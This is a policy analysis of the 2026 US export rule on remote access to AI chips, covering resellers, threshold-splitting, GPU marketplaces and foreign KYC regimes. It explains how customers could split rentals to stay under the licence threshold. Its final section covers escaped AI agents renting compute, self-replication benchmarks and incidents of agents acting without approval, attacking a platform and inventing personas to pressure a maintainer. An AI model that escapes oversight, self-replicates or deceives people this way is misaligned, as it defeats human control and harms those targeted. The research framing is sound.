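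| B itself has a Chinese parent | 15.8 million | The same, even if B's own customers are all European |

In the third row, C has enlarged its order so that it can supply D. The rule still covers A despite the two resellers between A and D, because D gets its access "indirectly". This is a clear improvement on the 2024 proposal, under which it was uncertain whether anyone would have had to identify D if there were two foreign resellers in between.

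A is the firm most likely to need the licence, since it owns and operates the machines. B and C hold only log-ins and contracts. BIS could argue that one of them is the "other party making the transfer", because C decided to let D in, but it is hard to say that a firm transferred chips it never possessed. A distributor also needs a licence if it ships more chips to A knowing that they will be used to provide this kind of access. D has no obvious duty to apply for a licence, although BIS could add it to the Entity List.

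Suppose that C does not know D is Chinese, because D signed up through a company in Seoul and C has not asked who owns it. Section 744.24 depends on what the exporter, re-exporter or transferor knows, so C's ignorance does not settle whether A has broken the rule. If A has asked B about its large customers, B has asked C, and each has received a plausible answer about a Korean start-up, BIS would have trouble showing that A knew otherwise. Even if C knows who D is and lies about it, C's knowledge does not automatically become A's.

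A is at greater risk if nobody has asked, because deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge. A can see that 800 of B's chips are working together continuously on what looks like a single job. If the log-ins also come from Chinese addresses and B cannot say who the customer is, A has so many warning signs that it would struggle to claim it did not know.

How far A must look for such signs is less clear. BIS requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including any direct or indirect ownership by people in Macau or a D:5 country. A's customer is B, and even a thorough check of B's owners could tell A nothing about D. Tang reported the duty as one to identify "end users", which would require A to identify D, and BIS has a good argument for that reading based on the words "indirect access". But BIS does not list resellers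 among the firms that must do due diligence, so A might have to get D's name from two companies that have no duty of their own to find it out.

It may also matter when A learns who owns a customer. BIS's explanation does not mention knowledge in its sentence on data centres that later take on Chinese customers, although Morrison Foerster describe knowledge as a condition for transfers as well as exports. Suppose D starts work in March and A discovers who D's parent is in June. A can reasonably say that it did nothing wrong before then. Once it knows, its safe choices are to cut D back below the threshold, switch it off, or stop and apply for a licence.

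A may best protect itself by limiting the number of chips that could reach Chinese-owned companies. If B rented only 700 chips and A had no other customers with Chinese links, A could stay below the threshold whoever B's customers were. With larger resellers, A could set a contractual limit on how many chips may go to Chinese-owned companies, require B to impose the same limit on C, and demand regular totals. A would need totals it had some reason to trust, but not every customer's name.

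### A customer that splits its demand

D does not have to deceive anyone if it needs only a moderate number of chips. Suppose it wants 3,000 H100s. It rents 750 from each of four unrelated providers, in Japan, Norway, India and Poland, and truthfully tells each one that it is a Beijing company.

Each provider gives D 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold. If none of them has other Chinese customers, none needs a licence, even though D has 47.5 million TPP in total, nearly four times the threshold. The four sites belong to different companies and share no network, so they are not linked in any ordinary sense. Even if each provider knew about the other three, it would still be under the limit for its own data centre.

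How much D loses depends on how it uses the chips. To run a finished chatbot, it can put copies of the model at all four sites and direct each user to the nearest. It could also run separate experiments or train four smaller models. For these uses, four clusters of 750 chips are nearly as good as one of 3,000. Training a single large model across the four sites is harder, because the chips must constantly exchange results and connections between countries are far slower than those inside a building. D could use methods that exchange results less often, but training would be somewhat slower or the model somewhat worse.

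If D trained one model across all four sites, BIS might argue that D's own software had linked them. The sites would be sharing a workload through digital links, which fits part of the definition. But the definition describes facilities that work as a unified whole, and it would be strange if a customer could create such a whole without the providers noticing. Even if BIS was right, it would still have to show that a provider knew.

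Splitting rentals across data centres becomes impractical for the largest customers. At about 300 chips per data centre, D would need around 250 sites, each with no other large Chinese customer, to match Apex's apparent 76,000 Blackwell chips. Finding, contracting with and managing that many hosts would be a business in itself, and a reseller that offered to do it for D would be easy to notice. The rule is therefore much better at stopping one Chinese company from renting a giant cluster than at limiting the total that Chinese companies can rent. The standard reports from providers that Heim and colleagues proposed would help with the cases in between.

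### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The secretary of commerce can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

This requirement does not apply to chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as someone reports the shipments. Stan describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster place the duty on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. The exclusion covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still has to think about section 744.24:

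| Buyer of new chips | Access for Chinese companies | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, for a site in Johor | None | Yes, because of the country |
| American company, for a site in Johor | Below 12 million TPP | No, but someone must report the shipments |
| American company, for a site in Johor | Above 12 million TPP | Yes, because of the customers |
| Polish company, for a site in Warsaw | Below 12 million TPP | No |
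| Polish company, for a site in Warsaw | Above 12 million TPP | Yes, because of the customers |

This is far better for Poland than the Diffusion Rule, but worse in one respect for a local company in Malaysia, because the Diffusion Rule would have let it buy up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence. American cloud providers gain an advantage over local competitors.

A short list of countries also brings back a weakness that BIS pointed out in 2025, since smugglers can move to whichever country BIS watches least. BIS can partly address this by adding countries to the list, but it would normally do so only after chips had started to flow somewhere else.

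### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The new rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. It removes the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights from the regulations. That control on weights no longer applies when a Chinese company trains a large model on rented chips in Malaysia and sends the weights to China.

If BIS had simply repealed the Diffusion Rule, it might have removed an older control that the government still wanted. The requirement for a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world dates from November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved much of it into a different section of the EAR, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in guidance that May. The new rule describes this requirement as continuing and presents the control on remote access as "a logical extension" of it.

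Two other parts survive, according to Morrison Foerster: the exception for manufacturers that receive chips to store or build into servers, and the worldwide reach of the rule under which BIS claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Section 744.24 depends on that reach because most of these chips are made in Taiwan and a data centre in any country might buy them. BIS also restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries that the Diffusion Rule had absorbed into its worldwide system.

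BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The new rule also gives these companies fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer or its parent company is in a country to which exports need a licence. Without this change, a company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips might try to have its own design made in Taiwan.

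### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those deployments already needed a licence, the operators and their suppliers, including any who relied on the old advice, could face penalties for what they did before November 2026.

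BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 give the operators a strong defence for ordinary rentals. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* states flatly that, before the new rule, export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. BIS also describes section 744.24 as a "new" control, which suggests that what it covers was not already illegal.

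The government has a better case where the rental looked like a purchase. If a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance, took a claim on the equipment and was the only user, BIS could argue that the seller had been supplying that company all along, through a front. The 2023 requirement covered such a sale. I expect disputes to depend on the contracts, since the opinions from 2009 and 2014 did not address who had financed the machines. A statement in the introduction to a new rule cannot change what the law was in 2024, but it suggests which cases the government is considering.

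### Malaysia and the other affected governments

Malaysia has more to lose from the rule than most countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements.

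Johari also wanted the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data-centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The treatment of these services determines how much a Malaysian data centre must find out about its customers' customers. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and support for Malaysian companies.

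Malaysia's tone was sharper by 1 December, when Johari told parliament that the country lacked proper records of who was importing the chips and could not enforce the rules without them. He asked the United States for a list, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The admission is remarkable from a government that had approved 117 projects, but the request is reasonable because American sellers and BIS know who ordered the chips. Even a complete list of importers would not show who was renting the chips, so Malaysia would still have to get that information from the data centres.

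The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on American companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he rejected any conditions that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He was talking mainly about chip production, which has little to do with section 744.24. A Chinese-owned data centre in Johor that wants American chips needs an American licence whether Anwar agrees or not. His remarks are better read as a warning that Malaysia will not exclude Chinese business to keep its supply of Nvidia chips.

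BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia and Singapore had reasons to look cooperative before the rule appeared. Singapore had confirmed investigating Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia was investigating whether chips had later left the country. Tang reported that Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would not let itself be used to get around export controls.

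### The comments still to come

BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advise companies to concentrate on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres, and to consider objecting to the statements about past deployments. A clear rule on resellers would be at least as useful, because a data centre can count its own chips much more easily than it can identify a reseller's customers.

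The deadline falls about four weeks before existing services need their licences. BIS can change an interim final rule in response to comments, but it does not have to do so by 17 February. A data centre with a large Chinese customer therefore has to apply for a licence, reduce the customer's access or accept the risk before it knows whether the threshold will change.

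## Which providers the rules leave outside

BIS can make a data centre's operator ask who its customers' customers are only if one of its rules covers that data centre. Of the three main measures, the 2024 proposal covers providers that are American or operate in the United States, the Diffusion Rule mostly covers those that want more American-designed AI chips, and the 2026 remote access rule covers those that give Chinese companies access to many such chips abroad.

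Only the 2026 rule is in force. The table shows how each measure, as written, would treat nine kinds of provider.

| Kind of provider | 2024 proposal | Diffusion Rule | 2026 remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US clouds | Covered | Covered through the conditions on chips for their foreign sites | Foreign sites only |
| Smaller US GPU clouds | Covered | A red flag at home, conditions on chips abroad | Foreign sites only |
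| Foreign subsidiaries of US firms | Only if they resell an American service | Covered, together with the parent | Covered, but spared the five-country licence if someone reports the shipments |
| Foreign-owned clouds that use US chips and resell no US service | Outside, unless they operate in the United States | Covered when they bought new chips | Covered |
| Clouds that use Chinese chips | Only if American or in the United States | Outside | Outside in practice |
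| Landlords who rent only space and power | Outside | Affected only through the security rules for their tenants | Probably outside |
| Marketplaces for idle GPUs | Probably covered if American | Only through the owners' chip purchases | Only if one site passes the threshold |
| Decentralised networks paid in cryptocurrency | Unclear | The same | The same, in practice almost never |
| Owners of chips exported before the controls | Depends on who they are, not on the chips | No new condition on renting | Covered if they take on enough Chinese customers |

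### Foreign clouds with American chips

Which rule applies matters a great deal for providers such as Nscale, a British cloud company. Nscale gave Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. Spring supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for an American stock listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

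The 2024 proposal would not have required Nscale to identify Spring. Nscale is a British company selling time on its own machines in Norway, so it is not a U.S. person, and it does not resell an American provider's service. In 2021, some respondents had told the U.S. Department of Commerce that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers headquartered abroad, as Nscale is.

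The Diffusion Rule would have covered Nscale but made little difference to it. Britain and Norway were in the partner group, so Nscale could have bought the chips without a licence as long as it did not rent them out to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of full speed, 2,000 B200s would take about 21 months to perform that many operations.

Under the 2026 rule, the same chips come to roughly 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. If the arrangement is still running, Nscale needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue it, unless the exception for commercial recommender systems applies. It might apply, because TikTok depends on a recommender system.

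Nvidia and its distributors have added their own limits. Shortly before the rule appeared, Nvidia reportedly asked foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). On its 2025 figures, Nscale would have fallen well short of that share. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cited a CNBC report that chip sellers had told neoclouds, the newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, that they would not supply them if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms.

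That is much stricter than BIS's own threshold of 12 million TPP. A seller has reason to prefer the simpler test, because counting chips across linked halls is difficult and a mistake could lead to penalties. The seller also loses little by turning away one neocloud when others are waiting to buy. Such refusals could also affect providers that no rule covers, including small American ones. But they work only on a provider that needs more chips, and the seller can't see a reseller's customers any better than the provider can.

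### Chinese chips, old chips and landlords

A cloud provider that runs only on Huawei's Ascend chips has no American supply to lose. BIS still claims some authority over such providers. It warned in May 2025 that the production of these chips had probably violated American export rules, so a company that used them could be violating the rules too. A Malaysian operator that also buys from Nvidia has much more reason to heed this warning than a Shanghai operator that already expects no approvals from BIS. How much this gap in the rules matters depends mainly on how many good chips Chinese companies can make, which customer identification rules do not affect.

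Older American chips, by contrast, stay subject to the EAR wherever they are. The A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100, performs 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. A Singapore company that bought 3,000 A100s in 2021 needed no licence then, but it needs one now if it starts renting them all to a Beijing company. It takes 2,404 A100s to exceed the threshold, more than it would of newer, faster chips.

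If the Beijing company has been renting the A100s since 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has less control over the rental, as with others that began before the rule. BIS was also lenient earlier in the year, when its May guidance told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using, storing or servicing advanced chips because of that guidance, "until further notice". That passage was about an older licence requirement, so an operator would be unwise to treat it as an exemption from the November rule.

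Some of the old chips are in China. BIS wrote the new control to cover data centres "wherever located", so a Shanghai cloud provider that offers 3,000 old A100s to a new Chinese customer might technically need an American licence, though BIS would have great trouble finding out about the offer.

Landlords are outside for a better reason, as they sell no computing and have no log-ins to give anyone. But the 2026 rule is slightly unclear about them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that the duty to get a licence after a change of customers falls on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". A landlord may well own the data centre building. The last few words suggest that BIS means whoever controls the chips, which is the more sensible reading, but chips and buildings have different owners often enough that BIS should settle the point.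 According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), self-built data centres account for only 48 percent of live capacity in the United States, so much of the rest is presumably in buildings owned by someone else.

Extending the rules to data center landlords would add little information about users. A landlord could notice from a drop in power use that servers had been removed, but could not tell whether the servers' users were in Oslo or Beijing.

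### Data centres on American soil

Garcia Herrero, an economist, summarises the 2026 rule as requiring a licence for a data centre "anywhere" that serves Chinese companies, with a threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. The one large exception is data centres in the United States.

Suppose provider A has 5,000 H100s in Virginia, about 79 million TPP, and wants to rent all of them to D, an AI company in Beijing. Export law could apply at four points:

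1. **A buys the chips.** If they are already in the United States, this is a domestic sale. If they come from a factory in Taiwan, it is an import, because a re-export has to go from one foreign country to another.
2. **A turns out to have a Chinese parent.** BIS requires a licence to supply such companies, but only at destinations outside the United States, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. A Chinese-owned company can therefore take delivery in Virginia without an export licence.
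3. **D logs in from Beijing.** Under the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, A is selling a service and exports nothing.
4. **D becomes a large customer.** In Norway this would be a change of use that could count as an in-country transfer. In Virginia it can't be, because the EAR uses that term only for changes within a foreign country.

So A falls outside the rule for an ordinary rental. The words "wherever located" do not change this, because section 744.24 applies only to an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. BIS's stated purpose for the rule fits this reading. In its press release, BIS described the problem as remote computing through data centres "in third countries", and its explanation of the rule refers to computing power in "foreign data centers".

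"Wherever located" could still matter to a company with data halls in both places. For example, A's software might treat a hall in Virginia and one in Johor as a single pool, with D able to use 600 H100s in Virginia and 200 in Johor. The Johor chips alone are far below the threshold, but the two halls together give D 12.7 million TPP, so BIS might argue that A needs a licence to send those 200 chips to Malaysia. A could avoid the argument by serving D only from Virginia.

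The older limits on controlled software, sanctioned customers, and weapons or military-intelligence work still apply to A, but none of them affects a Beijing company that trains a shopping assistant.

As a result, a Norwegian data centre needs permission to rent D 800 chips, while an American one can rent it 5,000 without it. The Diffusion Rule's conditions, in CustomsMobile's copy, had avoided this mismatch for running finished models by tying any limit abroad to an equivalent one in the United States.

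No general duty currently requires A to find out who D is. The government can subpoena the records of a provider in Virginia, and the provider can switch off a customer the same day, but a subpoena helps only when an investigator already suspects someone. A defender of the current rules could also argue that they let American companies earn money that would otherwise go to foreign competitors. The 2024 proposal would have created a duty to identify customers for every American provider in this position, so its unfinished state matters most for domestic data centres.

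BIS may also have had little choice under the current export control statute. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed, would let BIS require licenses for remote use of chips in the United States.

The Cloud Security Act targets the same gap. Representative Josh Gottheimer, quoted by IANS, complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". But reporting under the bill is voluntary, so a provider would not have to report a customer or stop serving it.

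### Marketplaces and decentralised networks

A GPU marketplace matches owners of idle graphics processors with people who want to rent them. The owner, usually called the host, may be a data centre with spare capacity or someone with a gaming computer at home. Hosts and renters don't usually speak to each other.

Vast.ai is an American marketplace of this kind. In 2025, a renter could open an account with an email address, pay in advance by card or cryptocurrency, and start a machine with software of their choice. Renters did not normally have to show an identity document to sign up. Vast.ai checked hosts more closely, testing their machines for reliability and marking those in certified data centres, because renters care whether a machine will stay online.

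Akash Network has no central seller. A renter describes the machine it wants, hosts bid for the job, and the renter picks one. They record their agreement on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and the host draws its payment from a cryptocurrency deposit. In 2025, a renter needed only a digital wallet, which anyone can create without giving a name. The host saw the wallet's address. Akash's main developer, the American company Overclock Labs, also ran a website where people could pay by card, so at least the card company had a name. Akash also had auditors, but they vouched only for hosts.

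Both services may have tightened their checks since then. At the time, they asked renters for less than the 2024 proposal would have required. But an email address and a means of payment were also the usual minimum at ordinary clouds when Commerce asked in 2021.

Vast.ai would probably have been a U.S. IaaS provider under that proposal, because it is American and its customers have accounts with it and can run any software. The proposal might also have covered each American host. Commerce had refused to exempt small providers, so a student in Ohio renting out one gaming computer would arguably have been "offering" IaaS and would have needed a written customer identification program. Commerce estimated that developing one would cost $9,440, several times the price of the computer. It can hardly have intended this, and it could have solved the problem by making the marketplace responsible.

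With Akash there is no obvious firm to make responsible. The Blockchain Association (2024), a trade group with nearly 100 member companies, asked Commerce to confirm that participants in blockchain systems are neither IaaS providers nor resellers. It named developers, node operators and validators, the computers that check transactions. It made several arguments:

- A validator runs software that the blockchain's protocol has fixed in advance, while IaaS lets the customer run software that is "not predefined".
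- Participants may rent servers from Amazon or Google, but they use them for their own tasks and don't rent them on.
- An IaaS account is a "formal business relationship", and most participants have no such relationship with the system's users.
- Identity checks need a central firm to collect and store the information, and a blockchain has none.
- Transactions are public and permanent, so a leak connecting a name to a wallet would expose that person's entire history.

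The first argument is convincing for validators, because nobody can log into one and use it to attack a hospital or train a model. But the same argument works against a network like Akash. There, hosts supply processing to strangers who decide what to run, which is almost word for word the definition of IaaS.

The question of accounts is closer, and a court could rule either way. A renter and a host on Akash may deal with each other for an hour without learning each other's names, which does not sound like a formal business relationship. But they have agreed on a price and the blockchain records the terms, and Commerce's definition requires a relationship "in which details of such transactions are recorded".

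The association also argued that hackers generally do not use blockchain infrastructure to launch attacks, and that taking over a blockchain would require control of most of its computing power. The first claim is about blockchains in general and may not hold for networks that rent out computing. The second is about attacks on the blockchain itself, so it does not address what a renter does with a machine.

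Its strongest argument is a practical one about who would collect renters' names. Commerce could have required American hosts to do it, but some would have left the network or stopped accepting unknown renters, and a host in Vietnam would have carried on as before. Commerce could also have required Overclock Labs to identify customers of its website, but a renter who wanted to avoid the check could have used the network directly. The public ledger would give investigators some help. Many cryptocurrency exchanges identify their customers, so a payment may lead back to an exchange that knows the renter's name. Once investigators link that name to the wallet, they can see everything else the wallet has paid for.

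Nearly all of these hosts seem to be too small for the 2026 rule to cover. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card common on such marketplaces, has a TPP of about 5,300, so a host would need more than 2,200 of them at one site to pass the threshold. A Chinese company could rent 50 H100s from each of 60 foreign hosts and reach nearly four times the threshold in total without any host needing a licence.

BIS could respond that the network's software links the hosts. A marketplace does direct customers to free machines, which resembles the workload balancing in Morrison Foerster's account of linked data centres, but unrelated hosts do not copy each other's data and are not run by one operator. Even if BIS won that argument, a host with 50 chips could not know what the other 59 hosts were doing, so it would lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

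### India's 2022 directions and other countries' rules

A provider outside the US rules may still have to identify its customers under another country's law. India has gone furthest among large democracies. On 28 April 2022, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions to data centres, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide a user's internet address behind their own.

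The directions require these companies to record:

- the customer's validated name, address and telephone number
- the dates of the rental and the customer's purpose
- the internet addresses that the customer receives or uses
- the email address, internet address and time at sign-up
- the customer's "ownership pattern".

Providers must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions also require organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days.

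Most of this resembles the American proposal of 2024, but India applies the duty to every customer, so a provider does not have to work out who is foreign before deciding whom to check. That removes the problem ITIF raised, but it means collecting everyone's details. The directions also handle resale more simply. In the running example, C rents out virtual servers, so it has to identify D if they do business in India, however many companies stand between C and the owner of the machines. Because they name data centres separately, the directions appear to include landlords, whom all three American measures mostly ignore.

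CERT-In did not explain how a provider should validate a name, or how far up a chain of holding companies the "ownership pattern" goes, so a provider could comply with much less work than Commerce's rules on beneficial owners would have required. CERT-In later said that the directions also applied to companies abroad that serve users in India, which would include a marketplace like Vast.ai. But it has few means of enforcing them against a company with no office or servers in India.

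The VPN companies reacted most strongly. ExpressVPN removed its Indian servers in June 2022, and Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton VPN also removed theirs that year. ExpressVPN kept offering Indian internet addresses from servers in Singapore and Britain, so its customers could still appear to be in India, but the servers were out of CERT-In's physical reach. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister responsible, had told companies unwilling to follow the rules to leave.

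Other businesses objected to the directions but stayed in India. Eleven trade associations, including BSA, warned that the directions would make it harder to do business there, and especially criticised the six-hour deadline. CERT-In gave cloud, virtual-server and VPN providers three more months, until late September, to set up their customer checks. That September, SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the record-keeping duty in the Delhi High Court with support from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group. Two months later, Amazon opened a second group of Indian data centres, in Hyderabad.

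The Indian case suggests that identity rules drive out firms that sell anonymity much faster than firms that sell computing. A VPN company that records its customers' names undermines the anonymity it sells, while a large cloud provider already bills its customers and can ask them a few more questions. The case is some evidence against American critics' prediction that customers and providers would flee, though India is only one country, and big providers did not want to lose its market. It is less useful for judging whether the checks work, because there seems to be no public measurement of whether hackers now rent fewer Indian servers.

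The European Union has taken a narrower approach. Its 2022 NIS2 directive requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but its customer verification rules cover people who register domain names, a service Commerce excluded from its own proposal. A customer in Frankfurt may therefore have to verify their identity to register a website's domain name but not to rent the server that hosts it.

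China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires users of many internet services to give their real names, and Alibaba's cloud asks customers to verify their identity before they rent servers on the mainland. Someone who moves to a Chinese cloud to avoid American rules may therefore give more information than before. But that information would go to a company that answers to the Chinese government, and American investigators could not count on seeing it.

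## Whether the rules would stop an AI agent from renting computing power

Some researchers worry that an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself) could escape its developer's control, copy itself to rented servers and pay the bills on its own. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that shutting down such a system could be extraordinarily difficult if it were dangerous. But the agent would need chips to run on, so cloud providers might be able to stop it by refusing to serve it. Egan and Heim raised this possibility in a footnote in 2023. The officials who drafted the three US measures, however, had hackers and Chinese companies in mind.

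### The agent as a customer

Suppose that D in the running example is such an agent and wants to rent one server with eight AI chips from provider A.

The 2024 proposal comes closest to covering an AI agent that rents computing power, because it applied to rentals of any size. But the cloud provider's duties depended on whether the customer was foreign. An AI agent has no nationality, so the outcome would have depended on the name it gave. If the agent gave an American name, the provider would have used "reasonable due diligence" to check that claim and skipped the full verification. If it gave the name of a foreign company, the provider would have asked for the company's beneficial owners, whom Commerce defined as individuals. The agent is not an individual, so the provider would have checked whichever human owned the shares on paper, even if the agent made all the company's decisions. If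 that human did not exist, the check might have caught the agent.

The rules would have more trouble with a human who willingly helps D. If someone in Ohio opens an account and lets D use it, everything in A's file is true. That person could be called a reseller, but Commerce defined reselling as supplying a third party, and it is doubtful that software counts as one. The proposal's report on AI training would not have helped either, since D would only be running a finished model.

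The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the largest models. If such a model escaped and copied itself to a server abroad, it would be exporting those weights. It would not apply for a licence, so the control could have helped only indirectly, by giving developers and data centres a reason to guard the weights. The November 2026 rule removed the control.

Under the 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks at where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and D has no headquarters. If D came from a Beijing developer, BIS could argue that the rental was for that developer, but a developer that has lost control of its model isn't really receiving the computing power the model rents.

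### One server against the threshold

The volume test would exclude D anyway, because a server with eight H100s has 126,656 TPP, 1.06 percent of the 2026 threshold of 12 million.

A newer server changes this only slightly. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Nvidia's B300 at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 56,000 TPP per chip. An eight-chip server therefore has 448,000 TPP, which is 3.7 percent of the threshold. D could rent 26 of these servers at one data centre and stay below the threshold.

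Some models need much less than a full server. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which tested whether models could copy themselves to other machines, gives the hardware and prices for three open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download:

| Model | Chips for one copy | Price per hour | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | $1–2 | 0.04% |
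| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | $5–8 | 0.26% |

Running either of the smaller models nonstop for a month would cost roughly $700 to $1,400, and running the larger one would cost roughly $3,600 to $5,800. The best closed models probably need more chips than these, though *The Closing Window* describes frontier models as relatively small and says a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster that nobody monitors. Even a model that filled ten B300 servers would reach only 37 percent of the threshold.

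BIS could not fix this by lowering the threshold. It would have to cut the threshold by about 99 percent to cover a single H100 server, and a Norwegian data centre would then need a licence to rent one server to any Chinese company. But the data centre could still rent the same server to D without a licence if D used a Norwegian name.

### Whether agents can open accounts and pass identity checks

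The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing know-your-customer checks for financial services. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

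The leading models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it. The paper that introduced RepliBench in April 2025 had separately reported that models could start servers at cloud providers but had trouble with identity checks. The trouble with identity checks is mildly encouraging for supporters of KYC, but the models tested are now well over a year old.

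A 60 percent score also does not mean a 60 percent chance of escape. If D had to pass four stages in a row and had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. The true figure for those models could be much lower, because real providers are harder to deal with than a test and AISI did not require the models to stay undetected throughout. It could also be higher if D could keep trying.

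Agents have improved a great deal since summer 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an estimate that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every four months. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting escaped AI systems from public information, puts the doubling time at about seven months. At those rates, the tasks would have become between five and sixteen times as long over the roughly sixteen months since then.

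Newer tests focus on what an agent does once it has a machine to copy itself to. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* described experiments that gave agents a service to run on a group of computers. The agents had to keep the service available while demand changed, or while an automated process periodically shut parts of it down to free up resources. The experiments tested whether the agents would deploy complete working copies of themselves without human supervision.

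The May 2026 test went further by requiring agents to break into other machines, copy a model there and start it running. One of the smaller models in the table, Qwen3.6-27B, spread across four virtual machines on three continents. Leading closed models completed the whole process substantially more often than open-weight ones. The targets were simple, so the results are little evidence of how agents would fare against well-defended companies. *Signals in the Noise*, published a month later, states that current agents cannot replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. That statement is based on AISI's work from 2025, and the May 2026 results weaken it.

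In November, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposed estimating a model's ability to replicate by scoring each step separately and combining the success rates. The steps include finding the agent's files, retrieving the weights, copying them between machines and deploying them.

None of these steps involves paying for a server. Researchers seem to have published no scores in 2026 for how well agents open cloud accounts or pass providers' identity checks, even though many people now propose to rely on those checks. It seems safe to assume that a leading agent can fill in an ordinary sign-up form and start a server, since models could already do much of this in 2025. It is much less certain how often one would pass a check of identity documents.

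### What agents have done outside the tests

Agents start servers in ordinary use, on accounts that belong to people. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026, an agent whose operator had asked it to scan a hobbyist network launched five large Amazon servers without human approval and ran up a bill of $6,531 in a day. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. The cause was carelessness, and the agent had not escaped human control. An identity check would have made no difference because the account holder was a real customer, and a spending limit would have worked better.

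In July 2026, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, using machines at the cloud company Modal, where it had not opened an account. *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve* (Moyo, 2026) reports that, according to Modal, one of its customers had put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in. Modal could have had complete identity records for that customer and still have known nothing about the agent, though the records would have given investigators someone to contact.

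A third case is more worrying for anyone who relies on identity checks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. The agents, built on Anthropic and OpenAI models, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Nobody had asked them to do this, but AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so they had more freedom than a normal product. Inventing a persona for an online discussion is also far easier than passing a passport check.

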